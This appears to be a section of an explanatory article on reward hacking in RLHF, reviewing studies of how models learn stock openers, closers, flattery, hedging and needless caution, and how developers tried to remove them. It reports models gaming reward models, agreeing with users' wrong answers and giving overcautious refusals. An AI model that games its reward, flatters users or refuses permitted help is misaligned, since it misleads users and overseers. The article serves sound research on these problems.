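All these cases needed a person to notice something, or at least to suspect it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to detect over-optimized answers without deciding in advance what to look for. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them, before scoring it. Its training objective is to maximize

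$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here *X* is the full text, *S* is the compressed version and *Y* is the rater's choice. *I* measures how much information one gives about another. The first term rewards keeping whatever predicts the choice, and the second penalizes keeping anything else. This $\beta$ controls the compression and is unrelated to the penalty on the policy.

To find unusual answers, the team compared the policy's compressed answers with those of the starting model. If $\mu$ is the average of the starting model's answers and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, the squared distance of a new answer *s* is

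$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers hardly vary. If ordinary answers follow a bell curve in every direction, the squared distance for a 128-number summary averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time. The team flags answers above that threshold and tracks the share flagged during training. With a standard reward model, that share stayed low early on and then rose sharply.

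Miao and colleagues checked whether unusual answers were also bad ones by having GPT-4 label answers that were severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. The answers it flagged were consistently outliers across four models and 15 datasets. This pattern did not hold in a standard reward model's internal representation, where outliers were often acceptable answers.

In one example, a model asked about weird Christmas traditions gave a short list, then closed with "I hope this helps" and wished the user a joyous holiday season. It then offered further help, wished the user a great day, recommended curiosity and sent its best wishes twice. In another, the model wished a cactus grower happy and healthy plants, then started a new set of instructions about moving a succulent outdoors. In a third, the model refused to give advice on self-harm, listed ways of coping with stress, and ended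 by telling the user that they were loved and valued.

The researchers labeled the first two answers too verbose and the third too cautious. None of GPT-4's three criteria covers closers or praise, and the researchers counted neither, so a single "I hope this helps!" at the end of a sound answer would not violate the criteria. It might not trigger the distance measure either, because one short sentence may barely change the compressed version of an answer. The method also compares answers with those of the starting model, so it could easily miss a phrase that model already used often. It is better suited to catching the Christmas answer than an ordinary opener that has spread to most conversations.

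Miao and colleagues' training data may help explain the habits, although their detector doesn't identify which part of the reward caused them. They trained their reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that prompts about harm produced more over-optimized answers than ordinary requests did. InfoRM removed the problem on requests for help but did not fully remove it on prompts about harm. Anthropic had reported the same imbalance in 2022 with different models. The comparisons are therefore a plausible source of the cautious boilerplate, although the team did not test whether adding a reassuring line such as "you are loved and valued" raised an answer's score.

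## What happened when developers tried to train the phrases out

A developer who finds a stock phrase spreading can change the grader, subtract a penalty during training, or instruct the finished model not to use the phrase. Changing the reward also tests the cause: if a phrase spread because it earned a premium, removing the premium should make it rarer. A penalty is a weaker test, because it discourages a phrase whether or not the grader ever favored it. Under the exponential formula from the theory section, subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer with the phrase multiplies the phrase's odds by

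$$e^{(d-\lambda)/\beta}$$

which is below 1 even when the premium *d* is zero.

### A rubric that bans compliments

*Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For open-ended tasks, the model graded its own answers against a rubric. One rule forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" Another targets any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. A broader criterion favors a neutral tone over "unwarranted flattery". The padded egg answer from the first section would break the first rule and probably the second, but "I hope this helps!" breaks neither.

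The team warns that the rubric may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because the rules also exclude hedges and disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". The two rules, as printed, don't mention hedges, but "I might be wrong" is a comment on the answer's quality, and a grader that penalizes such comments could easily penalize an admission of doubt as it would a boast. The rubric also calls for a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expects a choice, which adds to the pressure to sound sure.

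*Kimi K2* doesn't report how often the model opened with a compliment before and after the rule, and it doesn't measure overconfidence, so we can't tell whether the ban worked or how much certainty it added. The ban didn't stop people from liking the model, which ranked fifth on the LMArena leaderboard in July 2025 with more than 3,000 votes, though that ranking also reflects everything else about the model.

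### Retraining reward models to dislike a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preference from the reward models themselves. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it. They kept the other answer labeled as the winner, then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

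The new pairs differ in both flattery and quality, so they don't isolate flattery the way the researchers' test pairs were meant to. They teach the reward model that flattery goes with worse answers, the reverse of the invented example in the theory section, where openers happened to go with better ones.

Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Two features account for the whole improvement:

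| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

The researchers attribute the increase for flattery to overcorrection. Their reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the flattering answer lost in every new pair, which pushed the models further from the human rate. Random ties, described in the theory section, would push the premium toward zero, not below it.

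The increase itself is small and hard to interpret, because people were too divided on the flattering rewrites for miscalibration to say much.

Retraining changed what the reward models preferred while barely affecting their average accuracy on a general benchmark. But the team didn't use the retrained reward models to train a language model, so the experiment can't show whether such a model would have flattered its users less.

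### Taking the hedge out of the score

Fein and colleagues left the reward model's weights alone and edited its activations, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes the score. They compared average activations with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction *p*. For a new answer with activations *h*, the correction is

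$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the activations' entire component along that direction. The average activations for hedged and plain answers are then equal on the examples used to find *p*. If the last layer is linear, the average penalty for the hedge on those examples is exactly zero.

The correction also worked on new questions. Before the correction, hedging the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterward, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

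The correction also made the scores depend more on whether a hedge was warranted. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the plain version of a right answer higher than the hedged one. After the correction, it scored the plain version higher on 65% of the questions it could answer and on only 34% of those it got wrong. This is close to the ideal described in the section on hedges, where a hedge lowers the score only when the doubt is unwarranted.

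The same correction worked poorly on agreement with the user. On a set of reasoning tasks, it made Skywork-Qwen-8B less likely to switch to a user's wrong answer, with the rate falling from 37% to 16%. But it also made the model less likely to abandon its own wrong answer for a user's right one, with that rate falling from 57% to 17%. On grade-school math, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures. The researchers argue that reward models represent agreement with a mistaken user much as they represent agreement with a correct one, so removing one also removes the other. They say that reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models are similarly hard to correct.

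"Great question!" might be easier to remove than agreement because it is a fixed phrase, like the hedge, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise has its own direction inside chat models. Fein and colleagues didn't test praise, and they checked how correction affected the selected answers only for length. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers, the length correction improved the choices of four. It is still unknown whether a policy trained on the corrected scores would hedge more appropriately.

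### A length penalty that cost accuracy

When a correction stops a policy from gaining by one habit, the policy may adopt another that the grader still rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their main evidence is the length-penalty experiment from the theory section, which used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

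| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice exams | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when a user asked "are you sure?" A developer who checked only length and exam scores would have missed this and called the penalty a success.

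The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points. About four fifths of that came from falling accuracy and the rest from rising confidence, so "pressure moved to confidence" describes only part of the damage. The accuracy loss also varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy at the strongest penalty.

Hedges may also have become rarer simply because they add tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so the stronger length penalty would subtract about 0.7 points, on top of what this reward model already deducts for doubt. "Hope this helps!" is about four tokens long and would lose 0.3 points, but the same reward model added about 0.92 points for that closer on Python questions, so it would still gain about 0.6. A length penalty could therefore remove useful hedges and leave an empty closer in place. The researchers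 did not count hedges or closers.

Their theory shows when a correction will have side effects. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and these features follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers. Let $\Sigma_{jk}$ be the covariance between features *j* and *k*, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Removing the reward for length (feature 1) changes the trained model's average confidence (feature 2) and quality (feature 3) by

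$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

Training a model to give shorter answers can also make it more confident, if its confident answers tend to be short, and lower the quality of its answers, if its longer ones tend to be better. Similarly, if the starting model's more thorough answers are also the ones that begin with "Great question!", removing the reward for openers makes the trained model less thorough, even though the opener itself adds nothing to the answer.

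These covariances are properties of the starting model, so a fixed set of test answers from elsewhere may not reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four starting models that share one reward model, one correction and one test set. All test-set scores are identical across the four cases, but optimization produces a clean success in one, a success with a side effect in another, a harmful substitution in the third and a loss of quality in the fourth. The remedy is to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure quality and the features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out a substitution.

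### Twenty penalties in 200 steps

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a model that acts as a counselor. They trained a reward model on the judgments of clinical psychologists. When they trained the counselor with that reward alone, the share of its replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in 200 training steps.

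Their system, Dynalize, adds penalties while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and may write a description of one bad habit that seems to earn reward. A smaller model then checks every new reply against all the current descriptions, and the policy receives

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

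A penalty lapses once no sampled reply triggers it. In this run the system wrote 20, including these:

| Step | Habit the penalty was written to stop |
|---|---|
| 5 | Telling clients what they have realized before they say so |
| 37 | Asking several questions at once |
| 47 | Filler openers such as "Nice." and "Okay, so" |
| 87 | A disclaimer before an observation, such as "tell me if this misses the mark" |
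| 97 | Offering a menu of options |
| 112 | Wrapping a question in qualifications |
| 152 | Dashes around an aside in nearly every clause |
| 167 | Reassurance that an exercise won't be a burden |
| 182 | Repeated reassurance that the client needn't do it perfectly |

"Okay" spread in this run just as it had without penalties, until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect. Filler openers then became much rarer, though some remained at the end. The timing is good evidence that the reward was causing the habit and that a large enough deduction could reverse it. It doesn't show that the psychologists liked "Okay", since the word may have been more common in replies they preferred for other reasons.

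The order of the list alone doesn't establish that the policy replaced fillers with disclaimers and then disclaimers with reassurance. The system adds at most one penalty at a time, so it would produce a sequence even if every habit had been present from the start. The run without penalties also developed the same habits. By the end, more than 90% of its replies showed at least one, and they averaged over four per reply, compared with fewer than two in the penalized run. If the policy had simply replaced each penalized habit with another on the list, the penalized run's average would not have been so much lower. The policy could still have switched to habits that nobody listed.

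The instructions for the language model that wrote the penalties listed "formulaic openers and closers" among the typical patterns to look for. The fact that it found some is therefore not independent evidence that they are the main problem.

Penalties improved the counseling as well as the style. On MindEval, a benchmark that scores simulated counseling sessions from 1 to 6, the model trained on reward alone peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the penalized model ended at 3.84. The judge was the same model that wrote the penalties, but two other judges also favored the penalized model, by similar or larger margins. The two models differed most in how natural and free of templates their replies sounded.

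Two of the penalties in the table punish tentative wording, so they carry the risk the Kimi team described. "Tell me if this misses the mark" invites a client to correct the counselor, which can be good practice. But the penalized model scored higher on clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, so any harm was too small to lower those averages. MindEval doesn't measure whether the remaining hedges matched real uncertainty.

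Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which a high-scoring reply with none of the 20 habits beat a reply with at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was as accurate as before (78.6% against 78.5%). A policy trained on it still got worse on MindEval while its reward kept rising.

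Most of the penalties in a run with the new reward model were for different habits: calling a client's remark "really useful", closing with "You got it. Talk soon!", and ending a conversation with a single curt word such as "Night." The curt replies suggest overcorrection, since many of the original habits made replies too long and the new pairs had taught the reward model to reject them. The praise is weaker evidence that retraining replaced old habits with new ones, because it also appeared when the team kept the original reward model and trained on conversations of up to four replies. Models in all three counseling runs asked several questions at once.

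The longer conversations, another possible fix, still left the reward model easy to exploit, and without penalties the benchmark score again rose and then fell. They could have helped because a reward model that sees the earlier replies could lower the score when every reply starts with "Okay", a pattern it can't detect from a single reply.

### Banning the phrase at run time

Developers can also put the rule in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic told the model never to start by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or the like. This rule is nearly the same as Kimi K2's, but it is part of the model's input and doesn't change the reward.

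The advantage is speed. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to limit the flattery a day before it began withdrawing the update.

Banning a phrase in the system prompt can hide the habit without removing it. The model in the theory section opens 73% of its answers with praise. If an instruction cuts the odds of an opener a hundredfold, users who get the instruction see openers in 2.6% of answers. Software companies that use the same model with their own system prompt still see them in 73%.

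Training the next model on answers written under the ban could reduce its use of openers, because those answers contain fewer openers to copy. An unchanged grader would undo that benefit. If the next model started with openers in only 0.02% of its answers, a premium of 0.49 with β = 0.1 would raise the rate to 2.6% after one round of training and 78% after a second.

A system prompt also gives little evidence of how the model picked up the phrase. A developer would write the same instruction whether raters had favored compliments, a reward model had learned to favor them by accident, or the model had copied them from its training examples.
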